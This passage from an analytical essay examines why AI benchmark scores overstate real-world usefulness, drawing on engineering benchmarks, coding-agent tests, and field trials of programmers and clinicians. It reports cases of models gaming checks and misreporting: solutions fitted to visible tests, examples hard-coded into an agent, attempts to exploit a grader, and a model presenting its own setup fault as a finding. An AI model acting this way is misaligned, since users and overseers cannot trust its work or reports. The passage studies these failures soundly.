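The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, co-author of the paper on elections and benchmarks, accepts most of the standard criticisms of benchmarks. But he argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that they have been much better at ranking models than at measuring them. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*.

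The evidence comes mainly from image recognition in the 2010s. A model's accuracy often changed a great deal from one set of pictures to another, even when the sets were similar, but the ranking of models changed far less. Models that did better on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the time, also did better on other sets. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to match ImageNet only in size, and when they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

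If a new test is harder for every model by a similar amount, two models that scored 80% and 75% might drop to 65% and 60%. The original scores would be misleading, but the comparison between the models would still hold.

Hardt sets two conditions that language models often fail to meet. The first is that the models have had comparable preparation for the test. Image models of that period had trained on the same pictures, whereas each language model has its own undisclosed mixture of web text, example answers and RL tasks. A weaker model may lead because its developer trained it on problems much like those in the test. The second condition is that the ranking comes from one task, because combining tasks brings back the instability that Zhang and Hardt measured. Models A and B would fail this condition even with perfect data, because their order is not the same on all three task types.

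Researchers can make preparation equal by giving every model the same training for the task just before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that benchmarks often rank models differently, even when they are meant to test similar skills, and that equal preparation brings the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses RL for this preparation, without any training data. Before this step, the ranking of models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, differed considerably from their ranking on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Afterwards the two rankings agreed much better. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed from the start and still agreed after the extra RL.

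These results support the view that unequal practice distorts many comparisons. They don't quite prove that the new rankings are more accurate, since a procedure could also make two tests agree by removing real differences between the models. Equal preparation shows which model learns or performs best after practice on the task, but customers usually use a model without preparing it first. Equal preparation also can't test transfer on its own, because every model has already practised the task. Comparing the models both with and without preparation would help to show how much of an RL gain comes from familiarity with a kind of test.

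Even a reliable ranking does not show that the best model is good enough for the job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried these two and four other models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

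## Tests that imitate working conditions

Employers usually can't list every case a piece of work will have to handle, or supply a program that decides whether the work is good enough. Several tests from 2026 reproduce parts of this situation by judging work on cases the agent never saw, or by the standard of a client or an employer. Scores on these tests are often far lower than on ordinary benchmarks, and there are at least three possible causes.

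Suppose a company gives an agent ten sample invoices and asks it to write a program to read its suppliers' invoices. The program may fail on a layout that isn't in the samples, which is a problem of new conditions. It may read every invoice correctly but have code so tangled that the company's engineers refuse to maintain it, which is a problem of stricter standards. Or it may count refunds as payments because nobody mentioned refunds, which is a problem of missing context. More varied test cases would expose the layout failure, a better grader would catch the tangled code, and a fuller request would have prevented the refund mistake. Many tests mix these causes, so a low score doesn't show which one a developer should work on.

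### Engineering work judged on hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of new conditions more directly than most studies. Specialists recruited by Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, wrote its 26 engineering tasks: eight in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing.

In one task the agent designs an electric aircraft, which a simulator flies 34 times in varying wind. In others it speeds up a database, designs cheaper concrete frames for buildings, or turns drawings of machine parts into editable 3D models. The agent gets a starting solution, documentation and some data, examples or tests, and has 4 to 18 hours. There is no pass mark, so it must decide when the work is finished. After it submits, a separate program grades the result on hidden cases, meant to be ones an engineer would expect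 from the task description.

Each task has its own reward, which Cole and colleagues convert to a common scale:

score = (reward − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is usually what the starting solution earns. The ceiling is the best attainable result, which is known exactly for some tasks and estimated for others, and the estimates may be too high or too low. In the aircraft task the baseline is 0.227 and the ceiling is 1, so a design that earns 0.6 scores 48%. This score doesn't mean that the design is about half as good as a human engineer's.

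Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task, 2,912 in all. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6%.

For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues also used the same formula to grade the finished work on the cases the agent had been able to see. The deployment gap is the score on these visible cases minus the score on the hidden ones. Because both scores use the same formula, the gap resembles the loss from changing the tasks, which the theory section wrote as *J*(*D*, *r*) − *J*(*U*, *r*). However, the gap describes what the agent built rather than the agent's skill. An agent may be able to design an aircraft for strong winds but still deliver one that flies well only in light winds, because it never tested the design in stronger ones.

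The gap averaged 17.6 points (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3), and every model had one. Its size depended heavily on how the visible cases related to the hidden ones.

| Visible cases | Tasks | Average gap | Largest gap in a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 54.3 (shortening a database script) |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 34.9 (arranging a program's functions in memory) |
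| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | 69.9 (filling cloud gaps in satellite images) |

Two tasks explicitly require transfer. In one, the agent must detect faulty bearings in machines it has no data from, and in the other, it must fill in cloud-covered parts of images of new regions. The gaps on these tasks are 67 and 70 points, and excluding both tasks lowers the overall average gap to 12 points.

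The gap varies widely around that average. Those two tasks and the database script account for just over half of the total gap, and the median gap is only 10.3 points. On seven of the nine tasks whose visible and hidden cases came from the same source, the gap averages about 2 points. Subtracting 18 points would therefore be a poor way to correct other benchmark scores.

Software was the least predictable area. About one software attempt in seven (134 of 896) passed every check on the visible cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. In a task to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. This resembles method B in the theory section's coding example, which fits the visible tests without solving the task.

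### What the visible cases can and can't reveal

Cole and colleagues gave each model the log from each run and asked it to forecast that run's score on the hidden cases. All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but only 55% of the ranges did.

The models predicted a drop of 5.5 points between visible and hidden cases, less than a third of the actual drop. They predicted it from logs after the runs, which may differ from judging the work while doing it, but the estimates that agents made during their runs were no better. Cole and colleagues found such estimates in 89% of runs, and the estimates were 25 points too high.

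The visible cases were much more useful for choosing between solutions. A random attempt scored an average of 25.8 on the hidden cases. Picking whichever of a model's eight attempts did best on the visible cases raised the average to 32.2. Picking the best attempt in hindsight would have raised it to 38.0, so the visible cases gave about half of the possible improvement. The fourteen models also ranked nearly the same on visible and hidden cases, with a correlation of 0.96. This fits Hardt's argument that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them.

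Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for the other thirteen models. It ranked eighth, but would have ranked fifth if only the visible cases had counted. In the task with drawings of machine parts, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and zero on two hidden parts of the same kinds, because it had missed details that the examples didn't contain. On the three tasks of this type, choosing Argon's attempts by their visible scores worked no better than choosing at random. Argon also tried to exploit the grading more often than any other model, but in only about 11 of its 208 runs, too few to explain the gap.

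A developer can usually trust visible cases to choose between versions of a solution, except when the agent has fitted its work closely to those cases, which is also when the visible score looks best. Across the 21 tasks, choosing by visible score helped less the more those scores exceeded the hidden ones.

### Why more checking did not help

Most agents already checked their work, so having them check more carefully might not reduce the deployment gap. On the tasks that involved reconstructing parts from drawings or scans, 92% of solutions by six models included a step that compared the reconstructed part with the input, as did 14 of Argon's 16 solutions. The solutions with this step had about the same deployment gap as those without it.

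Cole and colleagues also tested the remedy directly. They took finished work on two tasks, the concrete buildings and the arrangement of functions in memory, and gave agents one more hour to improve it. Some agents got a neutral instruction. The others had to compare every change with the current version on the visible cases, and keep the original if nothing did better. These agents resubmitted the work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the first group, but their hidden scores were no higher (a difference of −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7). When the extra hour made the work worse, the visible score had stayed the same or risen nearly nine times out of ten.

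Checking against the visible cases can only find errors that those cases trigger. If none of the ten sample invoices includes a refund, running the program on them a thousand times won't reveal that it handles refunds wrongly. In half of all runs the agent mentioned that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as overoptimistic as the rest.

However, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents wrote new, deliberately awkward test cases, because they were told to test on the cases they had.

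More time helped, and so did merely being told there was more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its stated limit was eight hours instead of four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The best model also depended on the deadline. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the normal time or less, but trailed it by 10 points at the full limit. An employer with a tight deadline might therefore prefer a model that ranks second on the main leaderboard.

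### What OWE-Bench can't show about RL

Cole and colleagues kept 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed automated checks. They rejected tasks on which a leading model averaged at least two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. Low scores are therefore partly a result of how they built the benchmark, as they acknowledge. The selection may also have widened the deployment gap. If two tasks are equally easy on the visible cases, the one whose solutions work better on the hidden cases is more likely to reach the two-thirds limit and be rejected.

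The tasks are also simulations. An aircraft that flies well in all 34 simulated flights might still fail in a real one, so even the hidden score only approximates success in use.

These results don't isolate the effect of RL, because Cole and colleagues tested only finished models, not versions from before RL. They suggest that one possible reason some agents fit their solutions to the test cases they can see is training that rewards passing visible tests, but they call this speculative and didn't test it for any model.

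The explanation is plausible, because such training could make method B more common. But any engineer who tunes a design on a handful of examples risks the same mistake, so a gap alone is not evidence of damage from RL. Testing the model just before and just after RL would be more informative, provided the earlier version scored high enough on the visible cases for a gap to be measurable.

### Agents that build other agents

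In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop in a test where coding agents build agents for other people. The builder gets a written request, such as one for an agent that translates scientific papers while keeping their layout. In most of the 25 tasks, it also gets two example cases for testing its work. The finished agent is then tested on six hidden cases, which also cover requirements that are in the request but not in the examples. A language model grades most of the results against criteria derived from the request.

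Ten tasks require building an agent from an empty folder, ten require adding features to an existing agent, and five require raising an existing agent's score on a benchmark. The main comparison used five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did not include the newest models. The highest average score was 19.1 out of 100 for building a new agent and 31.6 for adding features.

In 11 of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 on its examples. These 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one of them had the two examples written into its code. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers selected these 11 for their high scores on the examples. A follow-up gives a fairer figure because it covers all ten new agents, rebuilt with more time allowed per case. They averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden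 cases.

The five tasks that involve raising a benchmark score give the cleanest comparison, because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The versions the builders chose gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that used keywords to recognise the visible types of task, which raised its agent's visible score by 59.4 points and lowered its hidden score by 15.1.

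As well as overfitting, the new agents often crashed or ran out of time. These were the main reasons that 157 of 270 recorded runs on hidden cases failed before the grader could assess the work. Reading the code would not have revealed which agents were broken, because their code was rated about as highly as the rest. With the weakest builder left out, agents that scored zero averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the others averaged 45.8.

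Wang and colleagues also tried the remedy that Cole and colleagues left untested. On two tasks, they told the builder to write its own additional test cases and run the agent from start to finish. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on the other. Neither increase is convincing, because each condition had only three builds and the differences between builds were large, but self-written tests look somewhat more promising than repeated checks on the same examples.

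The number of examples mattered too. On slightly different versions of these two tasks, scores were around 30 points higher with two examples than with none. Four examples did no better than two on one task and worse on the other. More examples of the same sort may just give the builder more to fit.

### A program that was fast only on its own

A program's performance can depend as much on the software around it as on its inputs. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that optimised one layer of an image-recognition model by producing a new kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a graphics processor. The new kernel was substantially faster than the original when tested alone, but it made the full model slower.

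The new kernel's advantage depended on where its inputs were stored. In the isolated test, each run started with fresh random inputs, which the processor had to fetch from its slow main memory. The agent's new kernel did this well. In normal operation, the full model spent hardly any time on such fetches, because the previous layer had just produced the inputs and they were still in the cache, a small and much faster store close to the processor. The original kernel could read them from there at once, so the new kernel's advantage disappeared.

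Zeng and colleagues describe a related correctness problem, in which a kernel may read slightly past the end of its data. This error often goes unnoticed in an isolated test because the neighbouring memory is accessible, but it can crash the program when the kernel runs in a full model.

They dealt with both problems by accepting a new kernel only if it works and saves time inside the complete model. Their system still screens kernels in isolation first, because that is quick. This sped up all ten language models they tried, by an average factor of 3.9 on one type of processor and 7.0 on another. The comparison is with unoptimised software, so the gain over a well-tuned system would be smaller. The final test is practical because running the complete model takes little time. An equivalent test would be much harder for a bridge design or a legal strategy.

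### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A good score can be misleading even when the inputs and surroundings are not new. In most open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change before merging it into the code. They may reject a change that works, for instance because it duplicates an existing function or breaks one of the project's conventions.

*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) measured part of this difference using 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task comes with constraints derived from human reviewers' comments on code changes, and the agent is given these constraints. One set of tests checks whether the repair works, and another checks whether it meets the constraints. Four models produced 644 working repairs, of which 221 (about 34%) broke the constraints.

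The difference comes from the stricter standard, which in the earlier notation is the loss *J*(*U*, *r*) − *J*(*U*, *u*). New conditions can't explain it because both sets of tests judge the same code, and missing context can't because the agents knew the constraints. The measured difference covers only constraints that a program can check. A maintainer may also reject a repair because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the project's plans, so the share of working repairs that a maintainer would reject could be higher.

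A developer could add such constraints to the RL reward, but human graders or a reward model would still have to assess everything else a reviewer judges.

### Epoch's standard for its own employees

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by hand against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

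The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In another, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up.

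The average doesn't show how serious that second mistake is. Anyone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many of the other criteria it met. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't necessarily mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones.

The share of work that meets every criterion can be much lower than the share of criteria met. The table shows the share that meets every criterion when each piece of work has ten, assuming the chance of meeting each is independent of the others.

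| Chance of meeting each criterion | Share of work that meets all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real criteria aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail several at once, but the pattern still occurs in practice. On AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis with 91 tasks built around thousands of messy files, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria in June 2026 but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If RL raises the share of criteria met from 65% to 90%, the share of work an employer can use unrevised may rise from almost nothing to about a third.

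Epoch repeated the exercise for Hong's November report. All six models again fell short of the employee standard, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch rejects. The tasks also change over time. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful, but the average score can then stay the same while models take over more of the work.

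### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Its tasks are freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, with no partial credit.

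The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the automation rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came later.

The best rate is more than six times the original, but better models may not account for all of the increase. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models with better software for carrying out their actions, and on ARC-AGI-3 a similar change raised the same model's score by more than 30 points. As with OWE-Bench, comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of RL.

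The Remote Labor Index's 15.8% is compatible with Epoch's 65% because the index counts finished projects, while Epoch's average counts criteria met. An agent that did most of each freelance project well but got one important part wrong could score zero on the index. Neither figure translates directly into saved working time, since a professional might need ten minutes to correct one rejected project and two days to correct another.

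### Short requests and missing information

Benchmark tasks tend to be explained more fully than the requests people make in practice. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) compared programming requests from actual users with the problem descriptions in two versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. About 88% of the users' requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a little extra information, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

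Lee rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in several versions, changing the content and style of the request but keeping the bug and its correct fix the same. With realistic requests, the share of tasks that seven models solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and the ranking of the models sometimes changed.

Models did better when users explained how the software should behave and why they wanted the change, but most real requests include neither. Details of the user's computer and steps for reproducing the fault brought no measurable benefit, and casual wording had only a small effect.

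When a request gives little detail, a low score partly reflects the missing detail. If two different behaviours would both be reasonable, a competent programmer might choose the one that the benchmark's tests reject. At work, the programmer would ask which one the user wants. Asking a good question may therefore be more valuable for an agent than guessing well, but RL will encourage asking only if the training environment provides someone to answer and the reward doesn't penalise the delay.

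### Telling the causes apart

The sizes of these effects can't be used to rank the causes, because the 18 points in OWE-Bench, the 34% of working repairs in SWE-Gate and the 6.4 points in RealSWE come from different tasks, models and scales. The tests can still be compared by which parts of the situation each one changes.

| Comparison | Cases | Standard | Information in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
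| OWE-Bench, visible and hidden cases | New | Same | Same |
| The kernel, alone and in the full model | New surroundings | Same | Same |
| SWE-Gate, working repairs and review constraints | Same | Stricter | Same |
| RealSWE, detailed and realistic requests | Same | Same | Less |
| AgentSWE, examples and hidden cases | New | Covers more requirements | Same |
| Epoch's tasks and the Remote Labor Index, set against ordinary benchmarks | New | Stricter | Probably less |

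The tests at the bottom of the table are the most realistic, but their results are the hardest to interpret. If a model fails one of Epoch's tasks, it may lack a skill, work to a lower standard than Epoch's, or be missing information that every employee has. Epoch's notes on individual failures help to distinguish these causes, but the average score doesn't.

A single set of tasks could separate all three causes if each task were tested with all eight combinations of familiar or new cases, a lenient or strict grader, and a full or sparse request. Testing every combination matters because the causes may reinforce each other. For instance, an agent given a sparse request has to guess which unusual cases are important, so its score may drop more on new cases than it would with a full request.

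Researchers would have to use this design on the same model before and after training to study the effect of RL. If RL mainly taught the model to fit the tests it could see, its scores should rise on familiar cases with the lenient grader and much less in the other combinations. If RL made the model a better engineer, its scores should rise in all eight combinations, though not necessarily by the same amount.

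## Field trials and records of real use

In most of the tests described so far, an agent works alone on a task a researcher chose. In practice, a person chooses which jobs to hand over, writes the request, reads the result, and decides whether to use it. A field study therefore measures a model together with its users and their workplace. If the benefit is small, the model may have failed to generalise, but users may also have given it jobs that an older model could do just as well, or spent the time it saved checking its work.

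Most of the field evidence is about programming, and the results can look contradictory partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, of which a typical study used about five.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the open-source projects in the trial. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed,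 the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers were slower with AI and still believed, after months of practice, that it had made them faster. The estimated slowdown was 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so it may have been slight. Average times differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 19%.

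The programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, which strengthens the design. Studies that count finished tasks or lines of code can show a gain when people merely split their work into smaller pieces or write longer programs.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of the tools, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code averaging over a million lines per project. The tools were unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge of a long-standing contributor. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best.

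Only some of these causes concern the model. A person who has worked on a project for five years is a demanding comparison, and the same model might have saved a newcomer a lot of time. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on small, new projects. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. SWE-Gate measured this kind of failure to meet a stricter standard.

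The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. Its finding about misjudged benefits is less dated, because newer models don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust these results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

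Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. The larger problem is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

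Leaving out even a few tasks of this kind can greatly change the result. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by about half, from 38 hours to 19.1. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

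METR (2026) thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates are probably a lower bound. Measurements of how long tasks took had also become unreliable, because people worked on something else while an agent ran.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but respondents can again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value. The median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't previously worth the effort, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have shown well enough. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the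 smallest gains in value of any group.

### More merged code at Microsoft

Company records cover far more people than a trial and don't depend on anyone's memory. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using the coding agents Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. It counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a project.

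Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the records of engineers who never adopted either agent to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. To check the method, the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up starting date in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and got −1.1%.

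The comparison is with colleagues who already had AI in their code editors, so it measures the extra effect of agents. It doesn't fully account for differences between people who choose to adopt a tool and people who don't. Engineers also merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one, but a week full of easy coding could cause both the heavy use and the extra merges. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

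*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a similar gain from three earlier company experiments with 4,867 programmers, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. These figures don't contradict METR's first trial, because people who complete more tasks may be splitting their work differently or taking on jobs they would have skipped. Several engineers at Microsoft said they had made changes they would never have attempted before, a benefit that comparing time per fixed task doesn't measure.

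### Nineteen days without the better model

Trials that compare work done with AI to work done without it give little evidence of whether a higher benchmark score makes a model more useful. To test that, the same people need to work with both a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring model.

A US export control directive accidentally made it possible to compare two models in real use. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the directive cut off every customer's access to it until 1 July. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro against 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

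The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua used the comparison group to subtract changes that affected everyone. For example, if the Fable 5 users' share fell from 93% to 91% during the suspension while the others' fell from 92% to 91%, Hua would attribute one percentage point of the drop to losing the model.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also pooled five ordinary Claude upgrades in which the newer model scored at least 5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Among 1,208 programmers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

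However, the merge rate could have risen by at most 7.3 points, because the Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, programmers merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these data therefore mostly shows that programmers were satisfied with their own work. That is a much weaker standard than a maintainer's review, and METR has found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

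Hua therefore looked at outcomes with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 75% and didn't change. After an upgrade, programmers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval includes a 10% gain, which would matter to an employer, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. None of these measures would detect a model that needed fewer corrections or saved its user an hour on each change.

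Hua's explanation is that people mostly give models work that the older model could already do. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions did not get longer and the share of new features did not rise, which suggests that programmers didn't give the new models harder jobs. If so, a model can improve a great deal on hard problems without any visible effect on ordinary ones.

A pilot experiment with a demanding task fits this explanation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A script can nearly always be made a little faster, so a better model had room to help more. However, the experiment covered only one task, and Opus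 4.6 is weaker than the Opus 4.8 that most of Hua's programmers fell back on.

Like other comparisons of finished models, neither of these isolates RL, and the models may also differ in speed and usage limits.

### Medical advice and clinical notes

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested medical advice from language models in a randomised study with 1,298 participants (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 9 February 2026). The models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions far more often than members of the public did when using the same models.

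Since the models were the same in both cases, the problem must have arisen in the interaction between model and user. Suppose a model names the right condition in 90% of cases when it has a full description. If users mention the decisive symptoms 60% of the time, and recognise the right answer among the suggestions 70% of the time, only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 38% identify the condition. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would bring this to 42%, while getting users to mention the decisive symptoms 90% of the time would bring it to 57%.

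The users don't account for the whole loss. A good doctor asks about symptoms that a patient forgets to mention, but RL on complete written cases doesn't reward this. The model still had its medical knowledge in conversations with the public, but it may never have been trained to draw out information. Bean and colleagues' result doesn't cover models released since, some of which may ask better questions.

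Doctors have also tried AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several trials. In one, with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, a scribe called Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while Microsoft's DAX had no clear effect (−1.7%, with an interval from −9.4% to +5.9%). Microsoft had advertised savings of five minutes per consultation for a version of DAX. A separate study measured a saving of 46 seconds, and found that doctors spent more time on records after hours.

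The physicians in the Los Angeles trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the average saving depends on both how good the tool is and how often they used it. If Nabla saved nothing in the other visits, its 9.5% average saving means roughly 30% in the visits where physicians used it. They may well have switched it on where it helped most, so using it in every visit would probably save less than 30%.

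How much an AI assistant helps also depends on the user's experience. Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to the less experienced workers, and the best workers sometimes did slightly worse. The programmers in METR's first trial were highly experienced, so they were the kind of people who had the least to gain.

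Some negative effects appear only after a study would normally have ended. In another experiment in Lobentanzer's review, students who had used ChatGPT to study scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the others.

Collections of disappointing cases are weaker evidence than these trials. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments in which benchmark scores and usefulness diverged. The collection can show how this happens but not how often, and some of its systems, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm, are not language models. Lobentanzer's review includes the same alarm.

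### The limits that companies set

The limits companies place on an agent can also keep its abilities from showing. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in depth. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. About 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without further training, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results.

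A company that limits a model to ten steps gets little benefit from RL that teaches it to work through a hundred. Most of these companies also didn't train the model on their own tools, so their deployments tested how well it transferred to an unfamiliar environment.

Ritchie and colleagues think the restrictions reflect real weaknesses. They tested models from 2025 on 150 tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a name stored as one word in the database. Three models searched for the two-word name, got no results and told the customer the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way.

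Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a person supervise, but a survey can't show whether companies set their limits because of such failures or because of cost, habit or legal caution. The figures are also from 2025. A record of how error rates change when a company raises the limit from ten steps to fifty would be better evidence.

### Training on live use

A developer can make training more like real use by training on what its customers do. Cursor, which makes the editor used in METR's first trial, has published work on this approach. For a model that suggests code as someone types, the reward can depend on whether the user accepts the suggestion.

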